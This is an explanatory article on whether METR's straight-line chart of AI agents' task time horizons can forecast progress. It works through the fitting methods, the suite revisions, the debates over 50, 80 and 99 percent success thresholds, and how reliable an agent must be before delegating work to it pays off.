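# Can AI progress be forecast by extending straight-line trends? The critics' case, domain by domain and by success threshold

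## What does a straight-line AI capability chart measure?

An AI capability chart plots a measure of what AI models can do against their release dates. The best-known example comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California, that split off from another AI safety nonprofit in 2023. Private philanthropies provide most of its funding, and the big AI companies give it free computing credits but no money, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* from April 2026.

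METR's chart measures AI agents, which are models that use tools, such as a command line, to work through a task in many steps. For each frontier model (one of the most capable at the time of its release), the chart shows the length of software task that the model completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The points lie close to a straight line, and many forecasters extend that line to predict what AI will be able to do in one year or in five. The Indian Express compares the chart to Moore's Law, Intel cofounder Gordon Moore's prediction that the density of components on computer chips would keep doubling at a regular pace, which held for over 50 years.

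### Exponential growth on a logarithmic axis

On an ordinary axis, equal distances stand for equal differences. On a logarithmic axis they stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 hour to 2 is exactly as tall as the step from 20 hours to 40. A quantity that grows exponentially multiplies by the same factor in every period of the same length. It therefore climbs the same distance on a logarithmic axis in every period, and its path is a straight line. If H is the quantity, H₀ its value at the start, t the time elapsed and D the doubling time, then

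H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/D), and so log₂ H(t) = log₂ H₀ + t/D.

The second equation describes a straight line with slope 1/D, so halving the doubling time D makes the line twice as steep. Each doubling is the same distance up the line but adds more time than the one before. METR's series starts at two seconds, where a doubling adds two seconds, while a doubling from 40 hours adds 40 hours.

Extending the line assumes that D will stay the same, but the equation leaves out what caused the doublings. While the line rose, AI companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres and changed how they train models. An extrapolation assumes that these causes, or others as strong, will continue. Some readers of the chart doubt this. *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training that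 rewards a model for good answers) took up a sizable share of spending on computing.

Reading a straight line as steady progress also assumes that a doubling represents the same amount of progress wherever it falls on the axis. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models by fitting a flexible curve that converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. According to figures collected in Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the best models crossed most of that flat stretch between March 2023, when GPT-4 managed tasks of about 4 minutes, and December 2024, when o1 managed 40 minutes.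 Some of the growth in that period probably took less improvement than the same growth would have elsewhere on the axis. The flat stretch lies far below the level of today's models, so it matters more for interpreting past growth than for predicting the next doubling.

### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model is expected to succeed at a stated rate. This rate is the success threshold, and the headline figures use 50 percent.

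The researchers first assembled 170 tasks that take a person between one second and 30 hours. Sixty-six are single steps that take a few seconds and were written for the study. Another 97, from a collection called HCAST, take between a minute and 30 hours. The last seven, from RE-Bench, are machine learning research problems that take eight hours each. One three-second task asks which of four file names belongs to a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a script that does it. One eight-hour task is to achieve a thirtyfold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies. A program scores every task without human judgment.

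Next, professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, did the tasks. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of these timed attempts, called human baselines, which took 2,529 hours in all. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. This is an average taken on the logarithmic scale, so one very slow person does not raise it much. The researchers estimated times for the 21 tasks that had no baseline.

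Each agent then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers counted every attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks scored on a continuous scale, they set the threshold for success at human performance. On the RE-Bench problems, for instance, an agent had to match the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

The results go into a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100 percent on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones:

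p(success) = σ( β · (log h − log t) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here t is the time the task takes a human. Fitting the curve separately to each agent's record gives that agent's values of h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

If we use natural logarithms and set β to 1 for illustration, the formula reduces to h / (h + t). An agent with a two-hour horizon would then succeed at 80 percent of half-hour tasks, two thirds of one-hour tasks, half of two-hour tasks, a third of four-hour tasks and a fifth of eight-hour tasks. Raising h shifts the whole curve to the right. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve crosses 80 percent.

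Such a curve describes real agents fairly well on average. In the original data, the logarithm of the time a task takes humans accounts for roughly four fifths of the variation in success rates, though success drops abruptly between the single-step tasks of under a minute and everything longer.

The last step is to plot each model's horizon on a logarithmic axis against its release date and fit a straight line. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. This 3,300-fold increase amounts to nearly twelve doublings in a little over six years. The fitted line gives a doubling time of 207 days, just under seven months, and o3 is somewhat above the line.

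### What a two-hour horizon does and does not mean

The horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it takes a person, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR keeps its current figures. People often mistake the horizon for the length of time an agent can run on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go what a programmer would build up in stages.

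A manager also cannot safely hand over every task shorter than the horizon. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes on its first task suite. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. For the roughly two thirds with consistent results, success depended on whether the task suited the model, and a user cannot tell from the horizon alone which group a new task belongs to.

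Two details of the definition matter when reading large numbers off the chart. First, a task has to be one coherent piece of work, such as debugging a complicated system where each repair exposes the next fault. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks. Second, the human in the comparison is new to the project. METR suggests thinking of a new hire or a freelancer, since someone who knows the code would usually be quicker.

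### From seven months to 3.6

METR has rebuilt the chart twice since 2025, both times because it was running out of tasks that were hard for the models. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it and it no longer measures them well. An agent's time horizon is the point where its success curve crosses 50 percent. The curve bends downward only if the agent fails some tasks, so when it fails very few, that point lies beyond most of the tasks.

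The first revision, Time Horizon 1.1, came in January 2026. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. People had been timed on only five of those 31; the other times are estimates. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent. With older models lower and newer ones higher, the trend line since 2023 became steeper, and METR attributes the change mostly to the new mix of tasks. The slope therefore depends on the choice of tasks as well as on the models.

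New models soon reached the limit of what this suite could measure as well. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released about two and a half months later, had one of about twelve. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) did not take the twelve-hour figure literally, even though she works at METR, because the suite was nearly saturated. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks.

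The second revision followed on 20 November 2026, when METR published results on a new suite, Time Horizon 2, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The suite includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites a report in *MIT Technology Review*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks of about a working week, and the doubling time across the two suites is 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The article adds that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. The upper end of the chart's vertical axis is therefore based more on experts' guesses about how long a task would take than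 on measured times.

The published doubling times look closer together than they are, because small differences compound. The right-hand column converts each into growth over a year.

| Suite and models | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Original suite, models from 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, with the old figures for models before 2023 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
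| Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| Both suites, November 2026 | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | 10-fold |

The November figure is faster than the January revision's trend since 2023 but slower than its trend since 2024, so it does not by itself show a new acceleration.

The slope of the line is more reliable than the height of any single point. If every horizon were too high by the same factor, correcting the error would lower the whole line without changing its slope, because dividing by a constant subtracts the same amount from every logarithm. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times and for the attempts at which people failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but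 counting the failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The reanalysis could not check for one bias. If METR's stronger testers tended to get the harder tasks, the error would grow or shrink as the horizons lengthen, which could change the slope.

### A second yardstick: the Epoch Capabilities Index

Because models keep reaching the top of METR's task suites, forecasters also use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI computes from a model's results on many benchmarks. The method estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so it can rank models that never took the same test. The author and investor Ramez Naam likens the index to an IQ score in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Its points have no natural unit such as hours, and steady progress appears as a straight line on a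 linear axis. The blogger Zvi noted in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra caught up with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the index in November 2026.

Among the models METR had tested, a gain of about five ECI points went with each doubling of the 80% horizon, Naam reports. Epoch AI puts progress since late 2024 at 14 points a year. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. At five points per doubling, these rates imply doubling times of 4.3 and 3.7 months, close to METR's 3.6. The five-point figure itself comes from METR's measurements, which weakens the support this match provides, but the match does suggest that METR's recent pace is not peculiar to one set of tasks.

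### Extending the line

The time the line takes to reach a given task length is the number of doublings between the present horizon and the target, multiplied by the doubling time. If the horizon is 40 hours (one working week) on 20 November 2026, a target of 200 hours (five working weeks) is five times as long, or log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 doublings away. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes about 8.4 months, so the line reaches 200 hours at the end of July 2027. METR's naive extrapolation also gives July 2027.

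The answer depends heavily on the slope chosen. With the original doubling time of seven months, the same calculation gives more than 16 months, which puts the date in March 2028. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues expected a horizon of one working month, which they count as 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from 40 hours, at the current pace, the line reaches 167 hours in early July 2027, a year before that range begins.

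An error in the starting point distorts the forecast less. Suppose the true horizon on real work is only a tenth of what METR measures. Closing that gap takes 3.3 doublings, so if each doubling takes 3.6 months, every date on the line slips by about a year. The delay stays constant only if the true horizon remains a tenth of the measured one as tasks get longer. If performance on real work falls further behind the benchmark, the delay grows, and no single correction will fix the forecast.

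Critics of the chart mostly accept this arithmetic but dispute what the line measures. When Claude Mythos Preview appeared on the chart, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that it covers only software tasks and so supports no conclusion about everything else a person can do in 16 hours. He also objected that success half the time is a low bar, and that a curve drawn at 50 percent doesn't show whether anyone could rely on the work.

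## How much shorter are the tasks when 80 or 99 percent success is required?

Raising the 50 percent threshold that Marcus criticizes shortens the horizon by an amount that depends on how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Several curves describe that fall about equally well around 50 percent but differ near 99 percent. As Marcus points out, METR's chart has no data at 95 or 99 percent. Nobody has measured a 99 percent horizon for any model, so every such figure is an extrapolation.

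### Converting one threshold into another

In METR's logistic curve the conversion runs through the odds of success, which are the ratio of successes to failures. The odds are 1 at 50 percent, 4 at 80 percent and 99 at 99 percent. Statisticians call the logarithm of the odds the logit. Setting the success rate to q and solving the curve for task length gives

log t_q = log h − logit(q) / β,

where t_q is the horizon at success rate q, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. The logarithm of the horizon therefore falls in proportion to logit(q), and it falls faster when the curve is shallow. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, gives an equivalent formula in a March research note for METR (2026).

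When β is 1, the formula divides the 50 percent horizon by the odds of success. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, did this for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model on the chart. Its horizon was about an hour at 50 percent, 15 minutes at 80 percent and less than a minute at 99 percent. Ho called the 99 percent figure a naive extrapolation. He also noted that METR's human testers completed only about half of the one-hour tasks, though many failed for reasons that do not apply to an AI model, such as boredom or a pay scheme that made it worthwhile to give up early.

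For any other slope, the 50% and 80% horizons are enough to calculate the 99% horizon. The logit of 99% is 3.31 times the logit of 80%, so the 50% horizon is (t₅₀/t₈₀)^3.31 times as long as the 99% horizon. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours, the ratio is 5, and 5^3.31 is about 207. Its 99% horizon is therefore 10 hours divided by 207, or just under 3 minutes.

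The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He borrowed it from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. In his model an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need. One reason to expect this is that a task consists of many steps, any of which can end the attempt, and a longer task has more of them. The chance of success then decays like a radioactive substance:

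p(success) = 2^(−t/h), and so t_q = h · log₂(1/q).

The 50% horizon, h, is the agent's half-life. There is no slope left to estimate, so h determines the horizon at every other threshold. The 80% horizon is 0.32 times h, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of h. For the agent with a 10-hour half-life, the 80% horizon is 3.2 hours and the 99% horizon is about 9 minutes.

| Success rate | Logistic curve (80% horizon of 2 hours) | Constant hazard |
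|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 90% | 47 minutes | 91 minutes |
| 95% | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 99% | 3 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 99.9% | 12 seconds | 52 seconds |

Both columns have the same pattern at the bottom, where each additional nine of reliability costs a factor of ten or more.

### Do agents have a half-life?

Data on success rates have not settled which curve is right. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both curves to AI models' results on mathematical programming puzzles. The two fits ranked the models similarly and produced horizons of the same order of magnitude.

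Other researchers added a second parameter to Ord's curve, producing a Weibull curve, also standard in survival analysis, in which the risk per minute can rise or fall during a task. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), their fits showed a falling risk for current models, and Ord accepted in February 2026 that agents probably have no constant half-life. A Weibull curve through 10 hours at 50 percent and 2 hours at 80 percent reaches 99 percent at about 1.5 minutes, half the logistic figure.

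Zhao argues that the falling risk may be an illusion. Suppose every task carries a constant risk per minute, but some tasks are riskier than others. Among long tasks, the agent fails most of the risky ones, so its successes come mostly from the safe ones, and the average curve flattens as if the risk were falling. Zhao proves that a logistic horizon curve with β of 1 or less can always arise from such a mixture. A chart of success against task length therefore can't show whether the risk falls during a task.

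Repeated attempts at the same task carry more information. If all tasks had the same risk per minute, four successes in a row on one task would be as likely as one success on a task four times as long, so the horizon for four in a row would be four times shorter than the ordinary one. In METR's data it is only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, according to an analysis that Zhao cites. Failures therefore cluster on particular tasks more than the simple version of Ord's model allows. Zhao's estimates suggest that for five leading models on METR's original suite, the risk per minute rises with task length, but this rests on assumptions that the data cannot confirm. On the revised suite, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

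The choice of curve makes a modest practical difference to a forecaster. At 80 percent success, switching from the logistic to the constant-hazard curve changes the task length in the example from 2 hours to 3.2 hours. At 99 percent, the three curves give lengths from one and a half to nine minutes.

### What METR has published at 80 percent

METR reports an 80 percent horizon along with each 50 percent horizon. *tdko's Shortform*, by the LessWrong user tdo (2025), relays the figures for GPT-5. Its 80 percent horizon was 25 minutes, up from a previous best of 20 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the figures for Claude Opus 4.5. The 80 percent figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is derived from an adjustment in Barry's note for METR. The last column extends each model's logistic curve to 99 percent.

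| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Implied 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 1 hour | 15 min | 4 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 | 29 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 | 7 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 10.3 | 19 seconds |

From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon gained two minutes. Taken literally, the last column shows the 99% horizon shrinking over a year in which the 50% horizon grew twelvefold. The newer models may be no more reliable than the older ones, but a likelier explanation is that the slopes are poorly estimated, since the exponent of 3.31 magnifies any error in the ratio.

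METR has since found one such error. Until 3 March 2026 its fitting procedure included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve shallower than the data warranted. According to Barry, removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and generally raised 80% horizons. The first three rows of the table predate this correction.

The January 2026 suite revision also changed the figures. In February Thomas Kwa, lead author on METR's original study, put METR's 80% horizon for what he took to be Claude Opus 4.5 at 42 minutes, up from 27. With a 50% horizon of about five hours, the ratio of that model's 50% horizon to its 80% horizon drops from almost 11 to about 7, and the implied 99% horizon rises from 7 seconds to 27 seconds.

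Refits of the old data also suggest a smaller gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. Zhao, using a different procedure from METR's, estimated a slope of 1.11 for GPT-5 on the original suite, which makes the 50% horizon 3.5 times the 80% horizon instead of the published 5.5 times. If the 50% horizon stayed at 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5's 80% horizon would be about 40 minutes instead of 25.

### Does a stricter threshold only delay the date?

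METR's main reply to the reliability complaint is that the success threshold affects the height of the trend line but not its slope. In the first version of their study, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 212 days at 50 percent success and 213 days at 80 percent. METR therefore expects horizons at still higher success rates to follow a similar trend.

If that is right, converting a forecast is easy. The line for a stricter threshold runs parallel to the 50% line, and it reaches any given task length later by

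delay = D · log₂(t₅₀ / t_q),

where D is the doubling time. For the agent with horizons of 10 and 2 hours, log₂ 5 is 2.32 doublings, or 8.4 months at the recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling. At 99 percent the logistic curve gives 7.7 doublings, which take 28 months, and constant hazard gives 6.1 doublings, which take 22. With the older doubling time of seven months, the delay at 99 percent would be between three and a half and four and a half years. These delays are long enough to matter for planning, but a person who expects the trend to continue would still expect reliable agents soon after merely capable ones.

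The reply holds only if β stays constant from one generation of models to the next. Otherwise the term logit(q)/β, through which the threshold enters the formula for t_q, affects the growth rate. β cannot change under Ord's model, which gives every agent's curve the same shape, but it can under the logistic model, where small changes in β have large effects at high success thresholds.

Suppose that over a year the 50% horizon grows tenfold while the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons rises from 5 to 10. The 80% horizon then grows only fivefold, so its doubling time is 5.2 months, compared with 3.6 months for the 50% horizon. The ratio between the 50% and 99% horizons grows by a factor of 2^3.31, or about ten, so the 99% horizon barely grows at all.

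The ratios in the table widen by about that much between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6. In the year or so between those two models, the 50% horizon doubled 3.6 times and the 80% horizon doubled 2.2 times. This comparison uses only the end points and mixes two task suites and two versions of the fitting procedure, but the two trends do not look parallel.

The best counterevidence comes from testing the curves on data that wasn't used to fit them. Barry, in his note for METR, removed one family of similar tasks at a time, refitted the curves and checked their predictions on the missing family. Curves with one slope shared by all models predicted best. Fithian repeated the comparison with twelve scores, some of them specific to the 80% horizon, and the shared slope did better on eleven. Separate slopes apparently capture more noise than real differences between models.

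With a shared slope, Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of roughly 8 hours 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 35 minutes. The ratio is then close to 5, and the implied 99% horizon is about 2 minutes instead of 19 seconds. The ratio may therefore have widened largely because of the fitting method. But sharing a slope forces the lines to be parallel, so this fit cannot prove that they are. Evidence from other tasks is less favourable to METR's reply. Naam reports that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal research tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

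### Two horizons from one curve

The agreement between 212 and 213 days is also weaker evidence than it appears, because METR reads both horizons off the same two-parameter curve. In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa warned that the horizons at 20 and 80 percent are not fully independent of the one at 50 percent. If an agent gets better at very long tasks, where it succeeds a fifth of the time, its 80 percent horizon can fall because the improvement flattens the whole curve. Kwa described the 80 percent figure as something of an afterthought, meant as a check on the main result.

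Barry tested the strength of this coupling by altering the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded at every attempt on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, a strictly better record than its real one. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though no result on a long task had changed. The real model occasionally fails very easy tasks. The logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability, so the fit becomes shallower to accommodate them. This makes the 80% horizon too short and the 50% horizon too long.

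Barry also tried eleven other ways of drawing the curve, including simple averages that assume no particular shape. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of 2. Most of the alternatives gave a longer 80% horizon.

Errors in the human times have a similar effect. Barry estimates that four fifths of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and four fifths of experts' guesses within a factor of four. Some tasks that METR recorded as short are therefore actually long, and failures on them lower the apparent success rate on short tasks. Correcting for this might raise 80 percent horizons by about 20 percent, though Barry could not rule out anything from no change to a 50 percent increase.

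The 80% figure is exposed to these problems because it depends on the shape of the curve, but it has the advantage of lying well inside the range of tasks that METR has. In May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon had reached the end of the suite, while Marcus could still point to plenty of headroom at 80%. An 80% horizon measured directly from tasks of an hour or two could be a better guide to the newest models than a 50% horizon that depends on a handful of very long tasks.

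### Are the 80% horizons ten times too long?

Moss's (2026) reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, was much more critical than Barry's. Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons overstate what models can do by about an order of magnitude. His preferred figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's 15.

Moss used item response theory, the statistical method behind many school exams, which estimates each question's difficulty together with each student's ability. In his model, a task's difficulty depends on how long it takes a person and on a random component, because tasks of the same length are not equally hard. An 80 percent horizon can therefore mean two things. The typical horizon is the task length at which the agent has an 80 percent chance of completing a task of average difficulty for its length. The marginal horizon is the length at which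 the agent completes 80 percent of randomly chosen tasks of that length.

The typical and marginal horizons differ at 80 percent because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Suppose an agent attempts three tasks of equal length: one of average difficulty, one much easier and one much harder. If its chance of success on the average task is 80 percent, its chances on the others might be 99 and 17 percent, which makes its overall success rate only 65 percent. The easy task raises the overall rate only slightly because its chance can't exceed 100 percent, while the hard task lowers it much more. At 50 percent the two effects cancel (the chances might be 95, 50 and 5 percent), so the two horizons are the same.

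Moss rightly held that someone handing over an unfamiliar task should care about the marginal figure. He estimated a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and thought METR's method computed roughly that. Kwa replied in the comments on his post that METR's figure is closer to the marginal one. METR fits its curve to all attempts on all tasks, easy and hard, without estimating an average difficulty for each length, so the spread in difficulty already flattens the curve. Moss conceded that he had been wrong to call METR's figure typical, but he doubted that it was properly marginal either.

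Barry reported in the same discussion that he had built a similar model, also using the marginal definition, and that its 80% horizons for recent leading models were about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the disagreement came from the tasks whose length is only an estimate. Moss's model had a single term for all the scatter in difficulty, so it treated errors in those estimates as real differences between tasks. That exaggerates the number of unexpectedly hard tasks and shortens the marginal horizon.

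Barry's later work makes a tenfold overstatement hard to believe. One of the methods in his March note smooths the observed success rates of tasks of similar length, which is close to the definition of a marginal success rate. For Claude Opus 4.6 it gives an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 7 minutes, almost the same as the logistic curve's estimate. The human times still contain errors, and Moss thought that estimates of 80% horizons still depended heavily on the modeller's prior assumptions. An uncertainty of about a factor of two in either direction seems fair.

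Even if Moss were right, the stricter definition would only delay the forecast dates. His typical and marginal figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet differ by a factor of 26, or 4.7 doublings. At his estimated doubling time of 4.3 months, this would push every date back by about 20 months.

### What it would take to measure a 99% horizon

According to Kwa's note for METR, measuring a 99 percent horizon requires about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1 percent of tasks faulty.

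The number is 300 because failures are so rare at that level. An agent that succeeds 99 percent of the time fails about three tasks in 300, which is barely enough to estimate a rate. Testing on 30 tasks would be nearly useless, since an agent with a true success rate of only 95 percent has a one in five chance of completing them all. An agent that completes all 300 very probably has a true rate above 99 percent, because an agent at exactly 99 percent would do that only one time in twenty.

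The tasks in METR's revised suite range from one second to 30 hours. That range spans between eight and nine bands if the longest task in each band is four times the shortest. Filling them all would take about 2,500 tasks, and the suite has 228. In practice METR would only need to fill the bands around the expected horizon, but it does not know in advance where that is.

Repeating the same tasks is no substitute for adding new ones. Fithian found that in 83 percent of cases an agent either succeeded at every attempt on a task or failed at every attempt, compared with about 60 percent expected if attempts were independent. Ten attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each of ten tasks. The tasks also have to differ in kind. A uniform collection may leave out a rare type of problem that the agent can't solve, making the agent look more reliable than it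 is.

At a 99 percent threshold, the limit on faulty tasks is just as strict. If 2 percent of the tasks have a broken scoring program or misleading instructions, a perfect agent scores 98 percent. Its success rate doesn't reach 99 percent at any task length, so its 99% horizon is zero, like every other model's. The same faults would barely affect its 50% horizon.

Measuring a 99% horizon is difficult partly because of the tasks, which METR notes would have to be very short and therefore harder to design and time reliably. Under both the logistic and constant-hazard curves, an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours has a 99% horizon between 3 and 9 minutes. Fithian found that success rates hardly change between 2 and 30 minutes, so a shift of a fraction of a percentage point in an agent's success rate could move its 99% horizon from 2 minutes to 30.

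## What success rate does useful work need?

Marcus objects to the 50 percent standard because he regards unreliability as the central problem of generative AI. A reader replied beneath his post that the value of an agent depends on whether someone checks its work. A 50 percent success rate is a large gain for a researcher who reviews everything the agent produces and can discard the failures, but a disaster for a company that sends the output straight to customers.

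### When delegation pays

Suppose a task takes a person T hours, an agent completes it with probability p, and the agent's own running cost is small enough to ignore. The person checks the result, which takes c hours, and does the task from scratch if the agent has failed. The expected human time is then c + (1 − p)T, which is less than T when

c < pT.

If nobody checks, each failure costs L, the harm and later repair work counted in hours. The expected cost is (1 − p)L, which is less than T when

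p > 1 − T/L.

If an agent succeeds half the time at a four-hour task, delegating the task and checking the result saves time on average if the check takes less than two hours. With a half-hour check, the person spends an average of 2.5 hours instead of 4, and delegating would save time at any success rate above 12.5 percent, so the reader is right about this case. Marcus is right about the case where nobody checks and an undetected error wastes 400 hours, 100 times the length of the task. Delegating then saves four hours but loses an expected 200, and it breaks even only at 99 percent success.

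The reader's case also depends on a check that works. If the half-hour check misses 5 percent of the failures, and each missed failure adds 400 hours, the average time for delegating rises to 12.4 hours, three times as long as doing the task by hand. Delegating breaks even only if the check catches more than 99 percent of the failures. When errors take that much time, either the agent or the check must be highly reliable. Such a check takes little time for some kinds of work and a great deal for others.

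A company that already has a good check needs an even better agent before it should drop the check. In the example, a perfect half-hour check is worth keeping until the agent succeeds about 99.87 percent of the time. All these figures assume that people make no undetected errors. If people do, the break-even success rate for replacing them with an unchecked agent falls by their rate of undetected errors.

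### The rates that particular uses demand

The second formula also works in reverse, converting a required success rate into the cost of error that would justify it. For a four-hour task that nobody checks:

| Required success rate | Cost of an undetected error |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours |
| 90% | 40 hours (one working week) |
| 98% | 200 hours (five working weeks) |
| 99% | 400 hours (ten working weeks) |
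| 99.9% | 4,000 hours (about two working years) |
| 99.999% | 400,000 hours (about 200 working years) |

The lowest published requirement is in Kwa's January 2026 note for METR, where he wrote that tasks where reliability is critical and checking is hard are worth automating only at a success rate of at least 98 percent. In *New Paper*, a newsletter post about their research at Princeton, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan ask for 99.9 to 99.999 percent before an agent works alone where the stakes are high, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to get there. Aviation has a much stricter target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The figures for AI agents are expert judgments rather than calculations from measured losses.

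Engineers who build such systems give similar numbers. In *Software engineer on the real state of AI agents*, Jacobs reports that Utkarsh Kanwat, who has worked on more than a dozen of them, says production software must succeed more than 99.9 percent of the time. Kanwat points out that errors compound. If each step of a job succeeds 95 percent of the time and the steps are independent, a 20-step job succeeds only 36 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, the figure is 82 percent. His own agent for software operations works in only three to five steps, and a person confirms each one and can undo it.

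Many companies similarly keep a person in the loop. TechTarget's *AgenticOps for infrastructure faces a deterministic dilemma* describes a May 2026 survey of 330 IT professionals about managing computer networks. About 60 percent let AI recommend an action that a person then triggers, while 28.5 percent let it act alone, up from around 20 percent in earlier surveys. Trust, or the time needed to validate the technology, was chosen by 59.7 percent as the biggest barrier to letting AI act alone.

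### Why retries help less than they should

Letting an agent retry a task can make up for a low success rate. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a checker that recognizes successes without error, an agent that succeeds on 50 percent of attempts would complete the task within five attempts about 97 percent of the time.

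In practice, attempts at the same task are far from independent. METR found that on tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always solved about a third and always failed about a third. Retrying helps only with the remaining third, so the success rate would level off near two thirds. The true limit may be slightly higher, because METR makes only six attempts per task, and an agent that solves a task one time in ten will usually fail six times in a row. Dozens of attempts might solve some of the tasks that GPT-5 failed all six times, but somebody would have to check dozens of results.

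Another attempt is worthwhile when c < pT, where p is now the chance of success given the failures so far. If GPT-5 solves tasks in the mixed third half the time, its first attempt at a new task has a one in two chance of success. After one failure, the task is probably hopeless, and a second attempt has only a one in six chance. After two failures, the chance is one in ten. For a four-hour task, a second attempt saves time on average if the check takes less than 40 minutes, and a third only if it takes less than 24. With half-hour checks, allowing one retry lowers the average human time from 2.5 hours to 2.4. If attempts were independent, retrying until the agent succeeded would lower it to one hour.

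Failures also cluster in much newer models. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 100 everyday assistant tasks based on real users' requests, with three attempts at each task in each configuration. GPT-6 Astra scored highest.

| GPT-6 Astra on ShellBench | Observed | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt succeeds | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| At least one of three succeeds | 75.1% | 95% |
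| All three succeed | 48.8% | 24% |

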